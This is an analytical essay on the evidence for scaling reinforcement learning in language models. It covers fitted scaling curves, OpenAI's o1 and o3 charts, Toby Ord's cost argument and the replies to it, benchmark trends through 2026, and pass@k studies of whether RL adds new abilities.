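The researchers tried between 8 and 2,048 attempts per problem. With more attempts, performance improved more slowly at first but kept improving for longer, so the best number of attempts rose with the budget before levelling off. On the easy problems, 512 attempts remained the best choice at the largest budgets. On the hard problems, the best number levelled off sooner. When the researchers cut the training set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best number fell to 256, and 512 attempts led to overfitting.

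They attribute the value of many attempts partly to interference between problems, where an update that helps with one problem makes the model worse at another. More attempts spread the improvement more evenly. A curve can flatten because the developer used too few attempts or problems, so a forecaster has reason to check whether anyone increased both before treating a plateau as a limit of RL.

Tan and colleagues trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 maths problems. For each size, the share of wrong answers fell roughly as a power of compute, and larger models generally improved faster. Fits to the models of up to 32 billion parameters predicted how quickly the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. The advantage of size shrank beyond 32 billion parameters. At small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed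 the 72-billion-parameter model because it could train for more steps with the same compute. The same formula fitted Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters.

Tan and colleagues' power law has no floor for wrong answers, so it implies that enough RL would bring them to zero. ScaleRL's longer run suggests that this is wrong. The power law probably describes the steep part of the S-curve well but predicts a run's final performance poorly.

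The effect of pretraining is hard to isolate in ordinary language models because training many base models is expensive. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chess instead. The researchers pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then gave them RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every correct move in a puzzle. The experiments covered 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, with RL compute from about 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP.

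Pretraining loss predicted almost exactly how the models would rank by puzzle score at the largest amount of RL compute (a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect match). Models that had seen more pretraining data also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Shen and colleagues found the same two patterns in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text, using 14 copies saved at different points in its pretraining.

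They also worked out how best to divide a compute budget between pretraining and RL. When the budget is small, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, since RL achieves little with a weak model. The best share for RL rose with the budget, from 5% to 32% for a 20-million-parameter model. The companies likewise spent little on RL at first and much more later. But the percentages come from small chess models and are no guide to the right split for a frontier system.

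Shen and colleagues fitted a straight line for most of this analysis because few of their runs were long enough to reveal a ceiling. Their results therefore show pretraining's effect on the rate of improvement more clearly than its effect on the ceiling. The runs of the 20-million-parameter models were long enough to fit an S-curve, and for these models better pretraining also went with a higher ceiling.

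### Transfer to other tasks

All these curves describe performance on problems like those in training. Performance on other tasks is much less predictable. Tan and colleagues' models improved on maths tests of every difficulty but gained very little in coding and science, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found that the same training can improve one base model and worsen another on the same task. The researchers trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Adding coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not make it better in general. When the researchers extended their fitted curves, the predictions were less reliable for coding and planning than for maths.

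Microsoft AI reports that including maths and science problems in training improved its model's software engineering and tool use, but training on those two neither helped nor harmed its maths and science. Khatri and colleagues trained one model on maths and coding together and got a regular curve for each. This suggests developers can improve several skills at once by training on all of them. A curve for one skill is weak evidence about skills outside the training set, so a forecast of general ability should account for how many kinds of checkable problem a developer can collect.

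### Coverage over many attempts

A model's average pass rate can rise because it solves problems that were previously out of reach, or because it more reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers separate the two using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If RL raised only reliability, its gains would be limited to problems that the base model can solve in a very large number of attempts.

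In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, RL most often raised pass@1 but lowered pass@1024 compared with the base model, especially in maths. The model solved more problems on a single try but fewer when given 1,024 tries. But on BoxNet, a task at which the base model rarely succeeded, RL on maths raised both Qwen's pass@1, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its pass@1024, from 34% to 51%.

The researchers looked for a cause by comparing solutions to 240 questions before and after RL. The trained model used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question, down from 3.24 before RL. However, 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. These strategies may have been rare rather than new, since 16 attempts are too few to show that the base model would never use them.

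Shen and colleagues could look more closely, because in chess they could calculate the probability the model assigned to every legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of a correct move that had started below 5%, but it also reinforced wrong moves. These effects partly cancelled out. For all but the smallest of the models tested, pass@16 stayed nearly flat during RL and sometimes fell slightly, and more pretraining often raised it more than additional RL did.

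*IsoCompute Playbook* adds that coverage depends on how the developer allocates compute. More attempts per problem improved the share of hard problems that the model could solve at least once in four tries, but on easy problems they mainly improved the share it solved all four times. Coverage can therefore rise or fall under RL. It seems most likely to rise when the base model seldom succeeds and the developer samples enough attempts to find the rare successes.

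### Longer forecasts with game-playing agents

Researchers can test forecasts over a wider range when training takes little compute. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. The agents are small networks trained from scratch, so they differ greatly from pretrained language models.

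The researchers at Google DeepMind fitted their formulas to runs of up to 10^17 FLOP and tested them at 10^18. They then refined the settings and used the formulas to plan a run at 10^19 and predict its performance. They measured performance in Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players, instead of raw game scores. Each pair of agents played the same levels, and the agent with the higher score on a level won it. Elo rose by about 220 to 240 points for every tenfold increase in compute.

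At ten times the fitted compute, the predicted win rates were off by about 6 percentage points. At a hundred times, they were off by about 11, and the predictions were too high in both games. The shortfall was about 80 Elo points, slightly more than the gain predicted from doubling compute. This is a respectable result for a hundredfold extrapolation, the longest tested in this group of studies.

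Raw scores gave much worse forecasts than Elo, and in Craftax they didn't fit the existing runs well. Elo is easier to extrapolate because it has no upper limit and changes more smoothly. But it measures only how agents perform against each other, so someone who knows that a future agent will beat today's in 80% of games still doesn't know which tasks it will be able to complete.

In Craftax, a larger network also outperformed a smaller one at 10^14 FLOP, fell behind at 3 × 10^14 and led again at 10^15, a reversal that a small test could easily have missed. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agents were giving up fighting enemies while learning to enter a dungeon, which earned more reward. During the switch the agent didn't need extra capacity, and the smaller network could train on more gameplay for the same compute. Because such effects depend on each game's rewards, the researchers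 doubt that one scaling law applies to all of RL.

### A large developer's run

MAI-Thinking-1 is an example of RL scaling by a company trying to build a product. The model has about a trillion parameters, of which it uses 35 billion for each token. Microsoft AI started RL from a model never trained on written-out reasoning, and reports gains that were roughly linear on a logarithmic axis over thousands of steps. The finished model scored 97% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

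These gains don't necessarily contradict the S-curve, because Microsoft AI changed the conditions as training went on. It raised the maximum answer length in stages from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, transferred its progress to newer base models, and reduced the numerical mismatch between the chips that generate answers and those that calculate updates. All three resemble changes that raised the ceiling in other experiments. A long straight climb may therefore consist of several S-curves, each with a higher ceiling than the one before. Microsoft AI doesn't present its results this way, but this interpretation would reconcile them with ScaleRL.

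It also means that the rise in scores is not a test of one fixed recipe. Later training steps can use far more compute than early ones because the answers are longer, so plotting scores against steps understates how much compute the gains took. The score on AIME 2025 is already 97%, so that benchmark can show little further progress.

Early in the run's development, small numerical errors sometimes built up until performance collapsed. Going back to an earlier saved copy often didn't help, because the damage had begun many steps before it became visible. Instead, the engineers gathered about a million of the model's successful answers, trained a fresh copy of the base model to imitate them, and resumed RL from there. Collapses became less frequent as the software improved. A public curve that shows only the successful stretches would omit the recovery work, which takes engineers' time as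 well as compute.

### How the evidence holds up

On the checklist for scaling curves, RL does worst on range.

| Experiment | How far the forecast went beyond the fitted data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 2 times the compute | Close |
| ScaleRL, mixture of experts | 2.8 times the compute | Close |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | Nearly 2 times the compute | Good for maths, less reliable for coding and planning |
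| Qwen2.5 family | A model 2.25 times larger | Close |
| Game-playing agents | 10 and 100 times the compute | Win rates off by about 6 and 11 points |

Apart from those for the game-playing agents, none of these forecasts extended even three times beyond its data. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 extended 1,000 and 10,000 times beyond their data.

Zheng and colleagues tuned learning rate and batch size together, testing 49 combinations for each of four network sizes at each of seven budgets. Khatri and colleagues mostly changed one thing at a time, which is understandable when a single test takes thousands of GPU-hours, so they may have missed combinations that would have helped one of the methods they rejected.

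Most of the language-model forecasts also come from extending a single run, whereas pretraining researchers would train a separate, larger model. ScaleRL avoids the learning-rate distortion that misled Kaplan's team because Khatri and colleagues kept the rate constant after a short warm-up. Their choice of formula is less well supported, because they used the 100,000-hour run to argue that the S-curve was better than a power law. A new run of a different size would test that choice properly.

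RL studies have better measurements, because they plot correct answers instead of loss. But the test problems usually come from the same collection as the training problems, and the results on transfer show how much that matters. Most of the studies also don't compare RL with the established alternative, more pretraining. Only the chess experiments vary both stages enough to show when a unit of compute helps more in RL than in pretraining.

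Khatri and colleagues used far less compute than frontier RL runs do. Microsoft AI gives the peak speed of the chips they used as 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, at which 100,000 GPU-hours would come to 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Microsoft AI's own pretraining achieved about 20% of the peak, which would reduce the figure to about 2 × 10^23, and RL usually uses chips less efficiently than pretraining because the model spends so much time writing answers. If half of Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP went to RL, its RL used more than a thousand times the lower figure.

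ScaleRL's largest run took as many GPU-hours as the RL training of an early reasoning model. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained with RL alone, also took 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, on older chips. They put this at 3.75% of pretraining compute, well below the 20% that Epoch AI cited for R1, so RL's share is uncertain even for a model whose developer published a good deal about it. Microsoft AI's largest RL job ran on 4,864 chips, which would use 100,000 GPU-hours in about 21 hours. Yet MAI-Thinking-1 is well short of the frontier in compute, since its pretraining took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a seventieth of Grok 4's total.

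The chess experiments stopped at 10^20 FLOP of RL, and the game-playing agents at 10^19. The largest known training run used about three orders of magnitude more RL compute than the largest of these controlled experiments, but the S-curve has held in a test spanning less than half an order of magnitude.

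## What can be inferred from the charts and statements of AI companies

The companies that do the largest RL runs publish very little data about them, so outsiders rely mostly on a few charts and on public statements by executives and researchers. OpenAI's two charts are the most informative, because together they cover about four orders of magnitude of RL compute, roughly twice the range of the longest ScaleRL run. They are good evidence that more RL kept raising scores on one mathematics exam, but much weaker evidence about how RL compares with pretraining. The best-known argument that RL scales badly nevertheless starts from these charts.

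### The o1 and o3 charts

OpenAI published the first chart with o1 in September 2024. Its two panels plot o1's accuracy on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, one against the compute used for RL and the other against inference compute. Both compute axes are logarithmic and have no numbers. The points rise fairly steadily in both panels. OpenAI added that the constraints on scaling this method differ substantially from those on pretraining, and that it was still investigating them.

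The second chart appeared in the livestream that launched o3 in April 2025. It plots AIME accuracy for o1 and o3 together, with o1's training covering three orders of magnitude of compute and o3's covering one more. Accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% between the first point and the last.

The presenters didn't explain the chart, so readers have to infer what its horizontal axis measures. Epoch AI concludes that it is almost certainly RL compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still solved a quarter of the problems, which would be very unlikely if the axis included pretraining. In that case, OpenAI would also have had to test many only partly pretrained versions of o1, which it had no obvious reason to do. The Decoder reports that an OpenAI researcher, McAleese, drew attention to the increased scale of RL in o3, which fits Epoch AI's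 conclusion.

The two charts show similar gains for each tenfold increase in compute. In the first, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, or 16 to 17 percentage points per tenfold increase. In the second, accuracy rose by 62 points over a ten-thousandfold increase, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. Extending the o1 line by another factor of ten would have given about the right result. But outsiders made this comparison afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than OpenAI's advance prediction of GPT-4's loss.

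The charts also do poorly on other parts of the checklist for scaling curves. OpenAI chose the test, and an AIME paper has only 15 questions, each worth almost 7 percentage points. Toby Ord, who has studied the charts closely, knew of no RL training curves from OpenAI for any other benchmark. We don't know how OpenAI tuned the runs, whether it changed the training problems between o1 and o3, or whether the points come from separate runs or from copies saved during one run. The line can't continue for another order of magnitude, because another 15.5 points would take o3's accuracy above 100%.

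### What the companies say about amounts

The charts give only ratios of compute, and outsiders can't work out the absolute amounts from how good a model is. Epoch AI describes two models that scored well with very different amounts of RL compute. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 10^23 FLOP of RL, less than 1% of what it took to pretrain the original base model, and scored about as well as o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 10^20 FLOP of RL, under 0.01% of its pretraining compute, and also scored impressively.

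Both developers took a shortcut by training their models, before RL, to imitate written-out reasoning, much of it from other companies' reasoning models. Nvidia used text from R1, and Microsoft used text from OpenAI's o3-mini. The totals don't include the compute used to build those earlier models. A company at the frontier has no better model to imitate, so it probably needs much more RL for the same result.

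Companies also don't make clear what they count as RL compute. A developer may run many experiments to find good problems and settings before the main run, and Epoch AI points out that even the relatively open companies don't report how much compute those experiments use. If the experiments have to grow along with the main run, scaling RL takes more compute than charts of training compute suggest.

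### Ord's argument that RL scales badly

In October 2025, Ord used OpenAI's charts to estimate that matching the gain from one generation of GPT models to the next would take about a million times as much RL compute.

1. In o1's inference panel, 100 times as much inference compute raises accuracy from about 20% to about 80%. Ord found similar climbs for Anthropic's first reasoning model on another version of AIME, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. He acknowledges that some models and tests show a shallower slope, or level off before 80%.
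2. In the RL panel, 100 times as much compute produces only about half that gain. At this slope, going from 20% to 80% takes four orders of magnitude instead of two. So 10,000 times as much RL buys what 100 times as much inference buys, and ten times as much RL buys what about three times as much inference buys.
3. To compare inference with pretraining, Ord takes from earlier work by Jones and by Epoch AI the estimate that 1,000 times as much inference is worth about 100 times as much training.
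4. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. By step 3, that equals three orders of magnitude of inference. By step 2, it equals six orders of magnitude of RL, or a factor of a million.

The quality of the evidence falls from one step to the next.

| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| Each panel of the o1 chart spans a factor of 100 in compute | Ord's reading of axes without numbers |
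| 100 times the inference takes accuracy from 20% to 80% | Read from the o1 chart, with similar results for other models |
| 100 times the RL takes accuracy from 33% to 66% | Read from the o1 chart, and supported by the o3 chart |
| 1,000 times the inference is worth 100 times the training | Assumed from earlier estimates |
| The exchange rate on AIME also holds for general ability | Assumed |
| The same rates hold across six orders of magnitude | Assumed |

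Ord tested the second step on later models. o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, which is what he expected if o3 had ten times as much RL as o1. o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 on tests of programming and science. That would fit the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, but OpenAI hasn't said how much RL GPT-5 had, so this comparison can't confirm the rule.

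Small changes to the inputs change the final figure a lot, because the argument adds up orders of magnitude. Ord calls the RL slope half the inference slope, but his readings of 33 points for RL and 60 for inference give a ratio of 0.55. With that ratio, the climb from 20% to 80% takes about 4,000 times as much RL instead of 10,000, and a GPT generation takes about 300,000 times as much instead of a million. If 100 times the inference improved a model as much as 100 times the training, the figure for a GPT generation would drop to 10,000, even with Ord's ratio of one half. The charts support the claim that RL raised AIME scores less than inference did per order of magnitude, but the factor of a million depends mainly on the assumptions.

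Ord's practical conclusion also relies on the rising cost of RL. He estimated that by October 2025 companies had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply that total by nearly a million. For Grok 4, this would mean replacing each of its 200,000 training chips with five data centres the size of the original, and using five years of the world's electricity. Ord thought one more tenfold increase might bring another jump in reasoning ability, but that RL could not be scaled cheaply after that.

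### Whether the penalty is permanent

Ord linked the shallow slope to the small amount of information that RL yields per operation. One commenter on his essay pointed out that these are different problems. Suppose a score rises with the logarithm of compute:

score = a + b × log C

If RL extracts a thousandth as much from each operation, C has to be a thousand times larger for the same result:

score = a + b × log(C/1,000) = a − 3b + b × log C

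With base-10 logarithms, the line moves down by 3b, but its slope is still b. A constant inefficiency raises the compute needed to get RL started without making each further tenfold increase less useful. The slope would be shallower only if RL became less efficient as training went on.

Ord accepted that his explanation didn't have the right form, and he and the commenter found a better one, which is that answers get longer during RL. In DeepSeek's chart for R1, they grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If the compute per step is proportional to answer length, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps. A hundred times the compute then allows only ten times as many steps, which by itself would halve the slope. The commenter suggested that the slope also falls because each reward provides less information once a model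 gets most answers right, and because repeated problems lead to overfitting.

This matters to a forecaster because developers can address some of these causes by limiting the length of answers and collecting more problems. The commenter argued that companies had good reason to neglect collecting problems at first, since RL compute was so cheap that it was easier to add more of it. As compute gets more expensive, they should spend relatively more on problems, and the slope should move back toward that of pretraining.

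Ord's figures imply that matching a tenfold increase in pretraining compute takes a thousandfold increase in RL compute. The commenter guessed that it would take roughly a 30-fold to 100-fold increase. The gap between these estimates becomes very large after a few orders of magnitude. The last column below shows how long the increase in RL compute would take if total training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and RL already accounts for most of it.

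| Orders of magnitude of RL to match one of pretraining | RL compute needed for a gain the size of a GPT generation | Time at fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | 100 times | 2.9 years |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 4.3 years |
| 2 | 10,000 times | 5.7 years |
| 3 (Ord) | 1,000,000 times | 8.6 years |

With the milder penalties, RL would improve models more slowly than pretraining but would still be usable. With Ord's penalty, companies would run out of electricity first. The commenter's range is a guess, and nobody has measured the penalty at frontier scale, but the range is based on a more plausible explanation of the shallow slope.

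Vladimir Nesov questioned how much RL's shallow slope matters. If pretraining keeps working, adding a method that scales more slowly doesn't make progress slower than it would be with pretraining alone. The slope becomes a serious problem only when companies run short of text, which Nesov expected at around 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. He also argued that RL can teach skills that models can't learn from ordinary text. For abilities that either method can teach, the best share for RL might be only 5% of compute, but companies might still use 70% for RL to get the abilities that only it can provide. A comparison based on one mathematics exam can't measure the value of those abilities.

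### Where extra inference stops helping

Ord's exchange rate treats RL and inference as substitutes. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that they aren't, because letting a model think longer helps only up to some level, and RL raises that level. GPT-5 is much better than GPT-4 even when both use a lot of inference. He asked whether Ord would expect the purely pretrained version of Grok 4, given 100 times as much inference, to match the finished model, which had perhaps 10,000 times as much RL. The exchange rate implies that it would, which seems very unlikely.

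OpenAI's results for o1 support Kokotajlo. GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training, answered 9.3% of AIME problems correctly on a single attempt. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised its score to 13.4%. o1 scored 74.4% on a single attempt and 83.3% with the same kind of vote. Using 64 times as much inference on GPT-4o in this way therefore closed only a small part of the gap with o1. Voting is only one way to use more inference, and usually not the best, but GPT-4o had not learned to use long reasoning well.

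*T1* (2025) tested the interaction more directly by comparing versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had received different amounts of RL, each under various limits on answer length. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose as the limit increased, and it rose more for the versions with more RL. So the value of extra inference depends on how much RL the model has already had, and an exchange rate measured on o1 may not apply to a model with much more or much less RL.

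Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning useful and said that most of its benefit came from this. He was concerned about the cost of inference, so the remaining disagreement was mostly about what people will pay. Kokotajlo expected the next three orders of magnitude of RL to help at least as much as the last three, because models that can do longer and harder tasks are worth more to customers. Ord noted that many consumers pay a little under $1 a day. He thought most people would pay at most about $10 a day in the near future, and that falling costs would let companies use about three times as much inference each year for the same price. On those figures, a thousandfold increase in inference for consumers would take roughly four years. He accepted that companies might pay far more for work such as programming, so the timeline may differ greatly between markets.

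### Amodei's claim and Patel's objection

The strongest public statement by a company leader came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Asked what was now scaling, Amodei said, "We're seeing the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training." He cited other companies' charts of mathematics scores rising with the logarithm of training time, and said Anthropic saw the same pattern on a wide variety of RL tasks, not only mathematics contests. He also said pretraining was still producing gains.

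Patel objected that pretraining had well-known public trends across many orders of magnitude of compute, whereas RL had "no publicly known scaling law". Taken literally, this was slightly out of date, because the ScaleRL study had published a fitted formula four months earlier. But that formula came from runs far smaller than the ones Amodei was describing. Amodei gave no range, slope or data for Anthropic's own runs, so his answer doesn't resolve the objection.

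It also contradicts Ord less directly than it seems to. "The same scaling" could mean that RL scores rise in a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which Ord accepts, at least for the middle part of the curve. It could also mean that a tenfold increase in RL compute is worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, which would refute him. Amodei's example, that scores are "log-linear" in training time, supports only the first meaning.

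Amodei's statement is more informative about breadth. He can see results on tasks for which no company has shown a chart like o1's, and he reported the same pattern on many of them. He compared the present stage of RL with the change from GPT-1 to GPT-2. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of text and didn't generalise well to other kinds. GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on a broad sample of the web, generalised better. He expects RL to generalise better too as companies move from mathematics to programming and then to many other tasks. The public experiments on transfer are less encouraging, but most involved training on only one or two kinds of problem, so those don't test what happens with hundreds.

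Amodei also runs a company whose value depends on continued scaling, which is a reason to discount his confidence somewhat. He was less sure about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. He said models were already generalising to such tasks from checkable ones, but that these tasks were still his one fundamental uncertainty, even over long periods.

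### Checking Ord's expectation against 2026

More than a year has passed since Ord's essay, long enough to look for the slowdown he thought likely, although he said it wasn't his main claim. The best single measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. It is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The first three scores below come from Epoch AI's data as of September 2026, and the last from its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, of 11 November.

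| Record-holding model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The record rose by about 14 points in the 13 months before Ord wrote and by about 24 in the 13 months after. Each score is uncertain by around three points either way, which is too little to hide a serious slowdown. Even if we take the top of GPT-5 Pro's range and the bottom of Fable 5's, the record rose by about 10 points a year between them, faster than the 6 points a year of models without reasoning training. Fable 5.2 also scored about six points above the trend line that Epoch AI had fitted to earlier reasoning models, at the top of the 90% range for its release date.

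So AI progress didn't slow, which counts against Ord's secondary expectation. But this is much weaker evidence about whether cheap RL scaling ended, because other inputs were increasing at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models. It also warned that companies had increased RL, increased inference compute and started producing long reasoning in the same few months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. If that date is right, something other than those models started the acceleration, but the dating method may not be precise enough to tell.

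A new benchmark record can reflect a larger inference budget as well as better training. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) cites measurements by the testing company Artificial Analysis in which Fable 5.2 wrote almost four times as many tokens as the median competing system. Each task took an average of 45 minutes and cost $26.54. By Ord's exchange rate, four times as much inference is worth about 16 times as much RL. These figures come from a different index and compare Fable 5.2 with a typical competitor instead of the previous record holder, so they don't show how much of its lead came from longer answers.

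Pretraining is another possible cause. Ord's pessimism was based on the assumption that growth in pretraining compute had stalled, leaving RL and inference to drive progress. If Amodei is right that pretraining continued to produce gains, the index could have kept rising even with no further increase in RL.

The pattern across subjects is weak evidence for RL. The measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where RL is easiest to apply. The fourth measure, which showed no acceleration, is based on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent RL training hasn't focused on working under such limits, which may explain the result. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, too little to be confident that progress didn't accelerate.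 Long reasoning also helps most in mathematics and programming, so the pattern doesn't distinguish the effect of RL from that of inference.

The index may also overstate progress on work that is harder to check. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None of them, including the two that lead the index, met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

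A direct test of Ord's claim would compare successive models' scores at the same answer length against the RL compute used to train each model. Charts of score against tokens already let us compare some OpenAI models at the same answer length. Relating those scores to RL compute would require companies to disclose how much they used, and the largest developers have given outsiders very little information about this since Grok 4.

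## Whether the gains come from reinforcement learning itself

When scores rise with RL compute, a forecaster still has to ask what the extra compute did. RL may improve a model's step-by-step reasoning, teach it to write longer answers, make it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, or strengthen a habit from pretraining that happens to suit one benchmark. Some newer models also keep improving when they work on a task for longer than they ever did in training. A different test can isolate each effect, and only one effect weakens the claim that RL scales.

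| Explanation of the gains | Test | What it would mean for a claim that RL scales |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | Compare models at equal answer length | The gains are real, but someone pays for part of them at every use |
| Abilities the base model already had | Give the base model many attempts | The gains are real, but the base model may limit them |
| Quirks of one model family | Hand out rewards at random, then try other families and newer tests | The claim fails for the affected models and tests |
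| Gains beyond the trained range | Let the model work past its longest training tasks | An RL run is worth more than scores at trained lengths suggest |

### Longer answers

Toby Ord measured the effect of longer answers by comparing the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model. He assumed that Anthropic had made the newer model by giving the older one more RL. He plotted test scores against the average number of tokens each model wrote, on a logarithmic axis. Users can set how long 3.7 Sonnet thinks, so it has several points on the plot, and they lie close to a straight line. The older model has one point, slightly below that line.

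The vertical gap between the point and the line is the gain at equal answer length, which Ord credits to RL. The rest of the improvement comes from moving along the line to longer answers. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the reasoning model scored 34 percentage points higher. RL accounted for 6 of those points, and answers about 30 times as long accounted for the other 28.

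| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond, PhD-level science questions | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME, a practice olympiad qualifier | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The last row is the least reliable because scores on that test come close to the limits of the scale, where a straight line can't continue. Ord says an S-shaped curve would give a less extreme split, though longer answers would still account for much more of the gain than RL. If 3.7 Sonnet also contained improvements other than RL, RL's share would be even smaller.

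But the older model could not have gained those 28 points just by writing more, for the same reason that extra attempts did so little for GPT-4o. The gain required both RL and the extra text, so no single division of the credit is correct. Ord's split better describes the costs. The developer pays for the 6 points once, in training, whereas someone pays for the 28 points every time the model answers a question.

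In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fitted an S-curve relating pretraining compute to scores for OpenAI's models without reasoning training, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's pretraining compute. The result was about 9 times on GPQA Diamond and around 10 times across three tests and several pairs of models, although the estimates for Anthropic's models ranged from 1 to 100. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts without reasoning training.

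Epoch AI also split the gain roughly evenly between training and longer thinking. Because these gains are multiples of compute, an even split of a tenfold gain means about 3.2 times from each. Ord attributes much less of the gain to RL, mainly because the two analyses treat 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking switched off differently. Epoch AI credited that version's whole advantage to training. But even with thinking off, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of its advantage came from longer answers. Ord removed this effect by comparing the models at equal length, which gives a better estimate of what RL adds when length is fixed. The two analyses also use different units, and a few percentage points can equal a large multiple of compute where the pretraining curve is shallow.

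The tenfold figure has other weaknesses. Epoch AI had few models to fit and could not rule out that some had been trained on the test questions. Its estimate may be too low because it ignored improvements in pretraining methods. The gain also varied by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, and reasoning models were little better than other models at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction.

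Longer answers can't explain all of the progress since then. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, compares models from several release periods at different token budgets. Models with more training compute score higher at any budget, and in every period performance stops rising past some number of tokens. A model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to reach the same performance. Training compute here includes pretraining, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of RL, but it shows that developers can't replace training with longer answers indefinitely.

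Growth in tokens per task can also be misleading. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a model may write more because it is doing a larger task that would also have taken a person longer. If both the size of the task and the cost of running the model grow tenfold, the model is no more expensive relative to a human worker. This problem affects comparisons of average token use across different kinds of work, but not Ord's tests, in which both models answer the same questions.

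### Abilities the base model already had

Researchers also use pass@k, the measure of success over many attempts, to test whether RL adds abilities. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves each of them 5% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 80% of the time and never solves the second. Averaged over the two problems, the scores are:

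| Attempts allowed (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

RL made the model eight times better on a single attempt, but the base model can solve more of the test with a hundred sampled answers to each problem. Researchers don't know p, the chance that a single answer is correct, so they draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k would include at least one correct answer. With one correct answer out of four and k = 2, that chance is one half.

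Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in real models. They gave models from before and after RL up to 1,024 attempts at each mathematics, programming or image-based problem. The RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. In one 32-billion-parameter comparison, the base model solved about 9 percentage points more of a science and mathematics test with 128 attempts per problem.

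The gap opened up as training went on. These are scores for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems it had not trained on:

| RL steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. The RL-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, and the starting model had solved 19 of them.

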